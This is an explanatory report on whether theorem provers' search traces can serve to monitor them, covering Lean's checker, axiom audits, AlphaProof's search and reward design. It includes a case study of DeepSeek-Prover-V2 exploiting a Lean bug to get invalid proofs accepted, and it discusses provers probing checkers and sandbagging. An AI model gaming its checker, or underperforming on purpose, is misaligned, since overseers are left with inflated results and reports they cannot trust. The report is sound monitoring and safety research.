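# Proof-search traces as a monitoring signal for automated theorem provers

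## What does an accepted formal proof establish, and what does it leave out?

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. AI provers often write their proofs for a proof assistant, which is software in which theorems and proofs are written as code that a machine can check. Lean is the most relevant proof assistant here. A prover may try thousands of steps, or thousands of whole proofs, before one passes Lean's check, and its developers normally publish only the one that passed. The search trace, which is the stored record of the whole search, might show behavior that the finished proof does not, such as the prover looking for bugs in the checking software or giving up early on purpose. How much the trace can add depends on what the finished proof already establishes.

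### From a statement to a verdict

A short theorem is enough to show Lean's parts. This one, adapted from an example in an introduction to the language titled *Lean*, is the claim that the square of an odd number is odd:

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ j, m = 2 * j + 1

theorem odd_square (m : Nat) (h : IsOdd m) : IsOdd (m * m) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := h
  rw [ha]
  exists 2 * a * a + 2 * a
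  grind
```

The first line defines a natural number m as odd when m = 2j + 1 for some j. The next line, up to the word "by", is the formal statement. Everything after "by" is a list of tactics, which are commands that advance a proof by changing the current goals.

The statement includes an assumption, h, that m is odd. The tactic `obtain` extracts from h a number a and the equation m = 2a + 1. The goal is to show that m × m is odd. `rw` replaces m with 2a + 1 in the goal, which now requires some j with (2a + 1)(2a + 1) = 2j + 1. `exists` supplies 2a² + 2a as j. Then `grind`, a general-purpose automation tactic, confirms that both sides equal 4a² + 4a + 1, and no goals are left.

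As the tactics run, Lean builds a separate object called the proof term. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a data structure that encodes the entire argument from axioms to conclusion. For a very small theorem, the proof term is almost readable. The proof that 3 is odd is a pair made up of the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the 1 is replaced with 2, Lean rejects the pair because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

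The finished term goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel checks that the term has the right type. It does not examine the tactics, and it checks a term that a mathematician wrote by hand in the same way as one that a neural network found on its millionth try. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including AI-generated code, as "untrusted search". A great strength of this design is that nobody has to trust the prover to trust the proof, but it also means that the kernel's verdict carries no information about the search.

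In practice, the checker consists of the kernel, the part of Lean that reads the file, and the scripts that run Lean and record a pass or a fail. The prover's output passes through all of this software before a person hears that a theorem has a proof.

### Sorry and the axiom audit

Suppose the writer of the theorem above cannot prove the last step and types `sorry` in place of `grind`. Lean still processes the file but prints a warning. Other theorems can then cite this one as though it had a proof. `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and it relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove any statement. People and provers often use it legitimately to mark unfinished work, but a theorem that depends on it is unproved.

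Other axioms can cause similar problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that if a file contains an axiom asserting some claim P, any solver can "prove" P by citing that axiom. The kernel will accept the proof, because P does follow from the axioms in the file.

The remedy is an axiom audit, which lists every axiom an accepted theorem depends on, including those used by other lemmas in its proof. In Lean the command is `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. For ordinary mathematics the list contains at most three standard axioms: `propext` (propositions that imply each other are equal), `Classical.choice` (one can pick an element from any nonempty type) and `Quot.sound` (elements linked by a relation become equal in the quotient by that relation). If the writer had left `sorry` in the odd-squares theorem, the list would also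 include `sorryAx`.

An unfamiliar axiom in the audit is a reason to investigate. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) prints the audit for a bogus proof that the security firm's researchers built to demonstrate a bug. Alongside Lean's three standard axioms, it lists one from `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result, so the reader has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. An extra axiom can also be harmless, since it may only mark a conditional theorem, one that holds if some result from elsewhere does.

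### What acceptance certifies

If the checker is sound, an accepted proof certifies that the formal statement follows in Lean's logic from the axioms listed in the audit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe five steps from an informal problem to a published score, with the kernel providing certainty at only one of them. People have to validate the other four by other means.

An accepted proof does not establish that T is the statement anyone meant to prove. A formal statement can drop a hypothesis or define a term wrongly, and a correct proof of it then proves something other than the intended claim. For example, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026. *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Superinteressante's interview with Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, reports that the proof passes Lean but that mathematicians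 still argue over whether it answers the original question.

Acceptance also doesn't show how the prover found the proof or what else it tried. Anthropic had its model Claude write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, after several earlier attempts at the whole project, Claude's agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, leaving about 800 out of the final version. That count doesn't include failed proof attempts, and it comes from Anthropic because no one could recover it by checking the proof.

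An accepted proof also doesn't show how much effort went into finding it. Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover for Lean, and measured how its results changed with the computing budget. Increasing the budget from 2 minutes to 12 hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip, raised the share of problems solved by more than ten percentage points on two sets of competition problems. Further training on variants of each unsolved problem, which took hundreds of TPU-days, added about 15 points more. The kernel's acceptance is the same whether a proof took two minutes or months of chip time. A failed attempt provides even less information, because there is no proof to inspect. The problem may have been too hard, the budget may have been too small, or the prover may not have made a real attempt.

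### The verdict as reward

Developers also use the checker's verdict to train provers. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Hubert and colleagues set this up for AlphaProof as a kind of game in which the position is the current set of hypotheses and goals, a move is a tactic, and each tactic subtracts one point. Play ends when Lean verifies a proof or time runs out. Training on these outcomes improves the network's policy, which suggests the tactics to try next, and its value, which estimates how far the current goal is from a proof. Such a score rewards reaching acceptance in few moves and doesn't distinguish a sound proof from a string of tactics that triggers a bug. If three tactics could trigger a flaw that closes a goal, the prover would score −3, compared with −40 for a sound proof forty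 tactics long, so training would favour the flaw. Training can only reinforce what the prover has happened to try, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to overstate the risk when they write that such provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". But the incentive is real, and at least some provers have acted on it. The reward also doesn't measure whether a formal statement has its intended meaning. AlphaProof practised on some 80 million statements that a language model had translated into Lean, whether or not the translations were faithful.

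### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The conjecture, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from a known family at the negative even integers. The zeros encode how the prime numbers are distributed among the integers. Alpöge released a four-page note and a Lean library of roughly 17 million lines, which is too much for any human to digest, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* observes.

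A day later came the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint certificate from Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics. It rests on four checks:

- The statement is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement for Mathlib more than a year before the proof, which makes it hard to suspect that anyone bent it to fit.
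- Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the library is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one. All of them worked from an inert export, out of reach of any malicious code in the source files.

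ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* cites an axiom audit in the public log of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, in which the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

At the start of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that nobody had substantiated a fundamental error in the proof. Two expositions in ordinary mathematical language, each more than a thousand pages long, had appeared by then, but AI had played a large part in preparing them and neither had yet had a full independent human review. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Asked about the prize, its president, Martin Bridson, said "We haven't decided", in a remark that The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes from the BBC. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted,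 in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that no human yet fully understands the proof. Axiom Math's follow-up, which extends the method to a wider family of zeta functions, compiles but still needs an audit. According to Root.cz, it rests on three declared external axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems they stand for.

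All this checking applies to the statement and the finished proof. A mathematician who cares only whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true can therefore ignore nearly everything Claude discarded, but someone who wants to know how Claude behaved has much less to work with. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge's note lists dated mathematical steps from October and November and credits Claude with one specific choice, the length of a chain of constructions known as theta lifts. He adds that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

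The library does contain some material left over from the search. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledges that it includes many unnecessary developments. But these all worked, and the library leaves out the false starts. On 25 November, Alpöge's colleague Luke Sernau and others, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same results and removes much of the leftover material. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reproduces remarks in which Sernau says he cannot disclose much about how they shortened it.

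### The search trace and its monitor

A search trace is the stored record of a prover's search: the steps it tried, the errors it received, the scores it assigned, the branches it abandoned, its failed attempts and the compute it used. A discarded attempt is any step, branch or whole proof that the prover tried but that does not appear in the final proof. A trace monitor is a person, an ordinary program or another AI model that reads these records and raises alarms.

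Four things might show up in a trace and matter to such a monitor:

- The prover may have probed the checker for a flaw that lets an invalid proof through, and its failed probes would sit among the discarded attempts.
- It may have leaned on a suspicious lemma, or closed a supposedly hard goal at once, because the formal statement does not say what its author meant.
- It may have used far more or far less compute than the difficulty of the problem would lead one to expect.
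- It may have deliberately done worse than it could, for instance by dropping a branch that its own scores rated as promising.

As of December 2026, no published system appears to monitor a prover's search for any of these on safety grounds. The case for doing so therefore rests partly on experiments with other kinds of AI system and partly on reasoning about what a trace should contain.

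## What does a prover record while it searches?

The information a search trace can contain depends on how the prover searches. AlphaProof tries one tactic at a time and gets a response from Lean after each. Other provers write a whole proof before Lean checks any of it, and many recent ones repeatedly edit a file, much as a programmer would. Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof's search in enough detail to follow it tactic by tactic.

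### One step of AlphaProof's search

Each step begins with the tactic state, the text that Lean shows a user during a proof, which lists the available hypotheses and the remaining goals. AlphaProof's network uses this text to produce a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each tactic the network suggests. The value is a negative number that estimates how many more tactics the goal needs, so −5 means about five more.

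AlphaProof then runs each suggested tactic in Lean. A tactic passes only if it runs without an error and builds a proof term that has the right type and contains no `sorry`. AlphaProof discards the tactics that fail, including any that exceed a time limit. When two tactics lead to the same state, it keeps only one, preferring shorter text and a faster run. The search tree therefore contains no failed tactics, so it would miss most of a prover's unsuccessful probes of the checker. To catch those, developers would have to log the policy's proposals before Lean validates them.

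Each tactic that passes becomes a branch of the tree and leads to a new tactic state. To decide where to extend the tree, AlphaProof starts at the original theorem and repeatedly follows the tactic with the highest score, until it reaches a state it has not yet explored. The score of tactic a in state s is

Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a | s)^(1/τ) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the search has followed a from s, and the sum runs over all the tactics b available at s. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave the tactic, τ is a setting that sharpens or flattens those probabilities, and c(s) grows slowly with the number of visits to s. Q = γ^(−V−1) converts the value V into a number between 0 and 1, where −V is the estimated number of tactics left and γ is a discount factor. If γ were 0.9, a tactic expected to finish the goal in one step would have Q = 1, and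 one expected to start a ten-tactic proof would have Q of about 0.39.

The first term favours tactics that seem close to a proof. The second favours tactics that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. After each extension, AlphaProof passes the new value estimate back up the path and updates the counts. It also samples more tactics from the policy at states that it visits often.

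AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt. Game-playing programs built on the same algorithm choose a move and then search again from the new position, but AlphaProof never has to commit to a tactic, so it never explicitly abandons a branch. The branch's visit count stops increasing, perhaps because another branch scored higher or because the search found a proof elsewhere. A monitor would have to infer from the visit counts and values which branches the prover rejected. It would also need copies of the tree from different times, because each update overwrites the previous totals.

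### Goals that split

Some tactics replace one goal with several. To prove "P and Q", for example, a prover can split the goal and prove both P and Q. AlphaProof gives each subgoal its own state and searches it as an independent problem, which produces an AND–OR tree. The prover needs one successful tactic at an OR node and a proof of every subgoal at an AND node. At AND nodes, AlphaProof uses 1 − Q in place of Q in the score, so it first searches the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. This saves work because the easy subgoals are useless if the hard one can't be proved.

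The split also affects the return, which is the total reward from a state to the end of the proof. AlphaProof gets −1 for each tactic, but when a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into two subgoals that need one and seven more tactics, while another splits it into two that need four each. Both proofs have nine tactics, but the first has a return of −8 and the second −5. Hubert and colleagues say that this rule encourages balanced splits. It also makes the return a poor measure of a proof's size, let alone of the effort behind it, because the second return would still be −5 if the split had produced ten more four-tactic subgoals.

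A monitor would need to account for two private axioms in this environment. To isolate one subgoal, the software fills in the others with an axiom called `internalSorry`, which can close any goal. The second axiom lets AlphaProof try to disprove a statement by turning the goal into its negation. It has the form (α → False) → α, which is inconsistent because taking α to be False gives a proof of False, from which everything follows. Lean's `private` keyword limits access to these axioms, which makes the prover less likely to use them in its own tactics. A monitor that flagged every proof term containing `internalSorry` would raise an alarm each time the software split a goal into subgoals. A tactic would be suspicious if the policy itself had written the axiom's name in it.

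An accepted proof could not contain such a tactic if the final check works as described. AlphaProof puts the full theorem and the proof it found into a file, runs the standard Lean command-line tool on it, and checks that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### A small search tree

Suppose that p, q and r are claims, that hp and hq are proofs of p and q, and that f is a proof that q implies r. The following theorem states that p and r both hold:

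```
theorem small (p q r : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) (f : q → r) : p ∧ r := by
  constructor
  · exact hp
  · apply f
    exact hq
```

`constructor` splits the goal into p and r, and `exact hp` closes p. Since q implies r, `apply f` changes the goal r into q, which `exact hq` closes. The proof has four tactics, and its longest branch has three (`constructor`, `apply f`, `exact hq`), so its return is −3.

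An AlphaProof-style search for this proof might try the tactics below, which are invented for illustration and grouped by goal.

| Current goal | Tactic | Lean's response | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ r | `exact hp` | Error: hp proves only p | Discarded |
| p ∧ r | `exfalso` | Valid: the goal becomes False | Tree only |
| p ∧ r | `constructor` | Valid: the goal splits into p and r | Tree and proof |
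| False | `assumption` | Error: no hypothesis matches | Discarded |
| False | `contradiction` | Error: the hypotheses do not conflict | Discarded |
| r | `exact hp` | Error: hp proves p | Discarded |
| r | `sorry` | Runs, but fails validation | Discarded |
| r | `apply f` | Valid: the goal becomes q | Tree and proof |
| q | `exact hq` | Valid: closes the goal | Tree and proof |
| p | `assumption` | Valid, but duplicates the next row | Merged |
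| p | `exact hp` | Valid: closes the goal | Tree and proof |

The search tried eleven tactics, seven of which are missing from the proof. A tree saved at the end of the search would contain only one of those seven, `exfalso`, and would omit the `sorry` and the errors. A single `sorry` is usually harmless, but a monitor could not count how often `sorry` occurred from the tree alone.

A full trace would also include the policy's probability for each tactic, visit counts, running times and values. A value of −2 after `constructor` would be exactly right, but a value of −9 after `exfalso` would be a mistake, because no number of tactics can prove False from these hypotheses. With these numbers, a reader could see why the search spent time on the `exfalso` branch.

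### Training on the problem itself

When search alone fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem it is trying to solve, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes variants of the theorem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and a program produces more by changing hypotheses or goals. AlphaProof keeps the variants that are valid Lean statements and uses promising ones to generate more, for up to 15 rounds. Hubert and colleagues report that this yields hundreds of thousands of variants for each theorem. A specialised copy of the network then tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original theorem, and learns from its successes.

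Each of the three problems that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took two to three days of this training. The final proofs are ordinary lists of tactics that show no sign of it, and the last search may show little. If the policy has learned the key step from the variants, the search can go almost straight to the proof, and the problem would look easy to a monitor that had only the last search tree. To trace where the key step came from, the monitor would need the variants, a record of which ones the network solved and when, and copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

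AlphaProof's training system passes along only part of this. It sends proofs and disproofs to the network and filters out failed attempts. The component that assigns problems keeps the recent outcomes for each one, which it uses to choose the next problem and its computing budget. Unless the developers log more, the only record of a failed attempt is therefore its entry among those outcomes.

The Olympiad also produced a different set of discarded attempts. Problem 1 asked for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. AlphaProof needed a proposed answer before it could prove one, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidates for such problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each. A wrong answer like "all integers" is easy to refute because when α = 1 and n = 2, the sum is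 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6, so surviving refutation was almost no evidence that a Problem 6 candidate was right. The final proofs mention only the correct answers. Unlike most of what a search leaves behind, a saved refutation would be certified evidence that a candidate is wrong, because Lean checks a disproof in the same way as a proof.

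### Whole proofs

Whole-proof sampling leaves a simpler record. The model writes a complete proof of the theorem, often after a long stretch of reasoning in English. Lean checks the proof, and the model starts again from scratch. A full log is a list of attempts, each with its text and Lean's response. It has no branches, visit counts or values.

The attempts are independent, so their order carries no information. A model that triggers an interesting error on its fifth attempt cannot follow it up on the sixth. The prover therefore can't easily investigate the checker during a run, but it may have learned an exploit in training and could use it on any attempt.

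These logs are long. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) measured about 317,000 tokens (word fragments) of output when Goedel-Prover-V2-8B made 32 attempts at a problem. That is nearly 10,000 tokens per attempt, and several hundred pages across all 32.

Some provers turn whole proofs into a tree. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system in which the model writes a complete proof, and the software cuts it at the first error and discards the rest. The software divides the working part into tactics, adds them to the tree, and later chooses a point in the tree from which the model writes a new ending. The tree differs from AlphaProof's record in two useful ways. It stores all the tactics when several lead to the same state, and it keeps the comments in which the model explained each step. But it lacks the discarded endings, which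 can be most of a proof and would show what the model planned to do next.

### Searching over plans

Bodla and Yang use a tree whose branches are plans in plain English. Their method divides the work into three roles, all of which one model can play. A decomposer proposes the next step of the plan in one sentence, such as to use induction on n. A critic scores the step's usefulness from 0 to 100. A generator then writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far.

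The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the "MCTS" of the title, which uses past rewards and visit counts to decide where to look next. From the root, the search repeatedly moves to the child n with the highest upper confidence bound, or UCB:

UCB(n) = Q(n) + √2 × √(ln N(parent of n) / N(n))

Q(n) is the node's average reward, and N counts visits. A child with no visits gets an infinite score, so the search tries every child once before it returns to any. Suppose a node has had ten visits. One of its children has an average reward of 1.2 over six visits, and another has a reward of 0.9 from a single visit. Their scores are about 2.1 and 3.0, so the search moves to the child with the lower average. A monitor that flagged every choice of a lower-rated branch would mostly flag normal exploration.

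A node's reward combines the average of five critic scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with the fraction of the generator's proofs that compile without a visible `sorry`. In the smallest of the main tests, the search runs for four rounds, adding four plan steps per round and generating two proofs per step. That produces 16 plan steps, 80 critic scores and 32 Lean proofs per problem.

The search uses very little of this text. Lean's server returns error messages, but Bodla and Yang deliberately keep them out of the model's input, where they would accumulate as the tree grew deeper. If one of two proofs compiles, the tree records only the score 1/2. A developer who saved only the tree would have a readable plan and a set of scores, but would not know whether the failed proof contained an algebra mistake or an attempt to exploit Lean. The successful proofs need to be saved too, because an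 axiom audit of the compiled proofs found some that depended on `sorryAx`.

### Agents that edit a file

Many of the newest provers are agents, in which a language model uses software tools in a loop and selects the next step each time. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, a 2026 survey of related systems, names several, including Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers trained it to call tools, and Aristotle, which combines tree search with informal reasoning.

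*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent that solved nine of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. In the agent's basic version, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a Lean file that contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The model reasons in English and edits the parts of the file that are marked as editable. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns any errors.

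At the end of a session, the SafeVerify tool compares the file with the original theorem and checks for tricks such as added axioms. If the file fails, Nexus restores the version from before the session. If it passes but still contains a `sorry`, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, and a new session begins.

The model's instructions include a warning that only the file's contents will reach the next session. Its reasoning, its failed edits and Lean's error messages are not passed on. If the theorem in the file has been tampered with when a session ends, Nexus discards that file, and the next session starts with no sign of the tampering. This protects the proof, but a monitor that read only the surviving files would miss the attempt.

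The full version of Nexus keeps more than the basic version. Several copies of the model work at once and share a database of unfinished proofs, or sketches. A cheaper model ranks the sketches seven at a time, and Nexus converts the rankings into Elo scores. It usually continues from a high-scoring sketch, with a bonus for those it has rarely used. The model can also call AlphaProof up to five times per session to work on individual subgoals, typically with a limit of 400 search simulations per subgoal. A cache stores the subgoals that AlphaProof has proved or disproved, so that no copy of the model repeats the work. The disproofs would be especially useful to a monitor, since each one shows that a sketch relied on a false claim. But the database, like the basic version's record, omits any sketch that fails to compile or alters the theorem.

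A full log can contain useful information that the finished proof lacks, as a session on Erdős problem 125 shows. The problem is whether the set of sums a + b has positive lower density, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. After five minutes of reasoning, the model answered no and wrote an outline with several lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but one of them in ten minutes. The model described the remaining lemma as "too monolithic" and split it into smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof proved in under three minutes. The finished proof contains these smaller lemmas, but the failed call that led to them appears only in the log.

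A log should also distinguish kinds of failure. *h1* (2026), which compares a newer prover with Nexus, reports that all of the newer prover's attempts at problem 125 ran into Lean timeouts. A log that stored only "pass" or "fail" would record these the same way as attempts with a mathematical error.

### When the certificate is the log

In SAT solvers, a proof and a search record can be nearly the same thing. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", and looks for an assignment of true or false to each variable that makes every clause true. If no such assignment exists, the solver can output a proof of this in the DRAT format, which lists the clauses it learned during the search.

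A solver might be given four clauses: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or z", and "not x or not z". It first guesses that x is false. The first clause then forces y to be true, but the second forces it to be false, so the solver rejects the guess and learns the clause "x". With x true, the last two clauses force z to be both true and false. This conflict doesn't depend on a guess, so the four clauses cannot all be true. The certificate has two lines: the learned clause "x" and an empty clause that stands for the contradiction. A separate program checks each line by assuming its opposite and following the forced values until they conflict.

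DRAT also allows some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding them cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. Other lines mark clauses as deleted, so the checking program can drop them.

This works because a SAT solver's dead ends rule out possible solutions. The failed guess above proved that no solution has x false, and the final argument depends on that fact. A failed Lean tactic usually shows only that the tactic did not work. The goal may still be provable another way, so the failure does not belong in a proof.

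Even a DRAT certificate records only part of the search. It leaves out the solver's guesses, the scores behind them and the time each step took. It can include learned clauses that the final contradiction never uses, so a reader can see some of the detours. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment instead, that assignment is the whole certificate, and it contains no more of the search than a Lean proof does.

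### What developers keep and publish

Hubert and colleagues released corrected benchmarks, pseudocode and a selection of AlphaProof's proofs. Their data statement says AlphaProof's components generated the training problems, the variants and the proofs used in training, but gives no place to download them. It does not mention search trees or failed attempts.

For Nexus, Tsoukalas and colleagues published all the Lean proofs and some versions in ordinary mathematical language. They evidently kept other records too, because their cost comparison uses the timing and cost of individual attempts, including unsuccessful ones, and they examined the highest-rated sketches from a sample of unsolved problems. So Google DeepMind still had at least some of the records a monitor would want after the searches ended.

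OpenAI's public mathematics repository also seems to contain mainly finished work. The bibliography of *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) lists it as a collection of manuscripts and Lean formalizations produced by an OpenAI model.

Bodla and Yang went further by looking for suspicious patterns in proofs that failed to compile as well as in those that passed. They also print their prompts and one flagged proof in full. Judging by their figures, storage doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to keeping such logs, at least for whole-proof sampling. At roughly four characters per token, 317,000 tokens per problem is little more than a megabyte of text. Tree searches that save every state and agents that run for thousands of sessions would need far more space, but a developer could keep the proposed tactics, Lean's responses and the rejected files without saving every intermediate state.

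## Have provers exploited their checkers, and what did their discarded attempts show?

At least one AI prover has learned to write invalid proofs that its checker accepted. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, came to rely on a flaw in Lean that hid missing proofs. Lean users worked this out from DeepSeek's published proofs and scores, without any record of the search. Bodla and Yang later found signs of the same behavior in the model's failed attempts. These seem to be the only discarded attempts by a prover that anyone has publicly examined for checker exploitation.

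### An unexpected skill

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested their 671B and 7B models on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The 671B model solved 49. The 7B model solved 13 that the larger one had missed, using a mode in which it writes the Lean proof without reasoning first. Ren and colleagues noticed that it often used two items from Lean's library for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and that the larger model's proofs did not use them. They presented this as a skill that the 7B model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

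The scores themselves were odd. With 1,024 attempts per problem, they were as follows:

| Benchmark | 7B, no reasoning | 7B, with reasoning | 671B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (mostly school competitions) | 73.2% | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks) | 24.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| PutnamBench | 23 of 658 | 11 of 658 | 16 of 658 |

The 7B model without reasoning came last of the three on miniF2F and ProofNet, and also on the paper's two other benchmarks, which used fewer attempts. It came first on PutnamBench, with more than twice as many solutions as the same model with reasoning. This could reflect a real strength in one area, so the scores alone don't prove that anything was wrong, but they were a good reason to read the proofs closely.

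Jiang (2025) started a thread, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, about the release on the Lean community's chat forum. A day later, Wang Jingting pointed out that the two sample proofs in the paper's appendix didn't seem to prove anything substantial. Both relied on a tactic that searches Lean's library for a lemma that fits the current goal. When this tactic can't finish the goal, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with a placeholder, as `sorry` does. Lean should then warn the user, but in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, a certain kind of unresolved type in the proof suppressed both the warning and later error messages. The items about cardinal numbers introduced such a type.

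Lean's kernel never accepted these proofs, and Lean left the theorems out of its list of proved results without printing an error. DeepSeek's checking script seems to have relied on the printed messages. Huajian Xin, who worked on this prover and its predecessor, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, told the forum that the earlier script relied on them and that the new one probably did too. An axiom audit, like the one AlphaProof runs on its final proofs, would have exposed the problem.

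The participants disagreed at first about whether the model had exploited anything. Jason Rute argued that it had. Thomas Zhu thought the missing warning was unrelated to the cardinal numbers, but he changed his mind after his own tests showed that they helped trigger the flaw. He wrote that the model had used them "completely out of the blue", and he suspected that the skill in DeepSeek's paper was really skill at exploiting a bug. Xin added that he had not seen the search tactic in any of the earlier prover's proofs. DeepSeek tested both provers in the same environment, so the earlier one could also have used the flaw, but apparently only the newer one learned to.

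The participants found one invalid proof among the 439 that DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, in addition to the two for PutnamBench. In a post on 5 May, Rute (2025) called the 7B model's repeated use of the pattern "especially suspicious" and asked DeepSeek to recheck every proof it had claimed. Bodla and Yang cite DeepSeek's paper for documentation of the exploit, so DeepSeek appears to have revised the passage about the new skill.

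### How training could spread an exploit

A model only has to write the search tactic once to find the exploit, as Zhu remarked, and training can do the rest. In each round of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, the model attempted 256 theorems and wrote 32 proofs of each. A proof earned a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each proof with the others for the same theorem. In its standard form, it gives proof i the score

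A(i) = (r(i) − m) / s

where r(i) is the proof's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 32 rewards. A positive score makes the model more likely to write similar proofs.

If 16 of the 32 proofs pass, each passing proof scores 1. If only one passes, it scores about 5.6, and each failure scores about −0.18. An accepted exploit therefore has the most influence when the model can rarely prove the theorem without one.

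In an earlier stage of training, DeepSeek repeatedly ran the model on problems it had not yet solved and added the proofs that passed to its training examples. Any invalid proof that passed would have become an example to imitate. This stage trained the non-reasoning mode, so the habit may have begun there, although Ren and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning.

A log of the training attempts could settle this. It would show when the model first combined the search tactic with the cardinal numbers, how often the combination passed, and how quickly it spread through the 8,192 proofs in each round of reinforcement learning.

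The model's reasoning would probably have been less useful. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) is a second forum discussion, about how to train provers when the checker may have flaws. Rute noted there that the participants had not seen the model's reasoning, and that the exploit might have looked like a legitimate step in it. In the mode that did so well on PutnamBench, the model wrote no separate reasoning, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had nothing to check. Its outputs on miniF2F averaged about 440 tokens in this mode, compared with about 4,500 when it reasoned first.

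### An audit of every accepted proof

Bodla and Yang measured how far the exploit inflated the 7B model's PutnamBench score. They ran the model on 659 problems, using both whole-proof sampling and their tree search over plans. They then audited the axioms of every proof that compiled and rejected any that depended on `sorryAx`. If a rejected proof contained the known pattern, they also removed the pattern and confirmed the proof no longer compiled.

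| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 of 44 (43%) |

The model had not really solved 31% to 44% of the problems it appeared to solve. With whole-proof sampling, quadrupling the attempts raised the apparent score by five problems but the real score by only one. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated how much the extra computing helped.

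The tree search led to more invalid solutions than whole-proof sampling. Bodla and Yang suggest that the search may amplify a tendency a model already has. They ran two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, through the same search, and neither produced an accepted proof that depended on `sorryAx`.

The shares in the table support them. The tree search also found more valid proofs, and at 128 attempts the two methods have almost the same share of invalid proofs. The gap of ten percentage points at 32 attempts could easily be chance, because the counts are small and each set-up was run only once. The counts are also too small to rule out that the search could encourage the exploit. An invalid proof that compiles raises the reward of the plan step that led to it, which makes the search more likely to return to that step.

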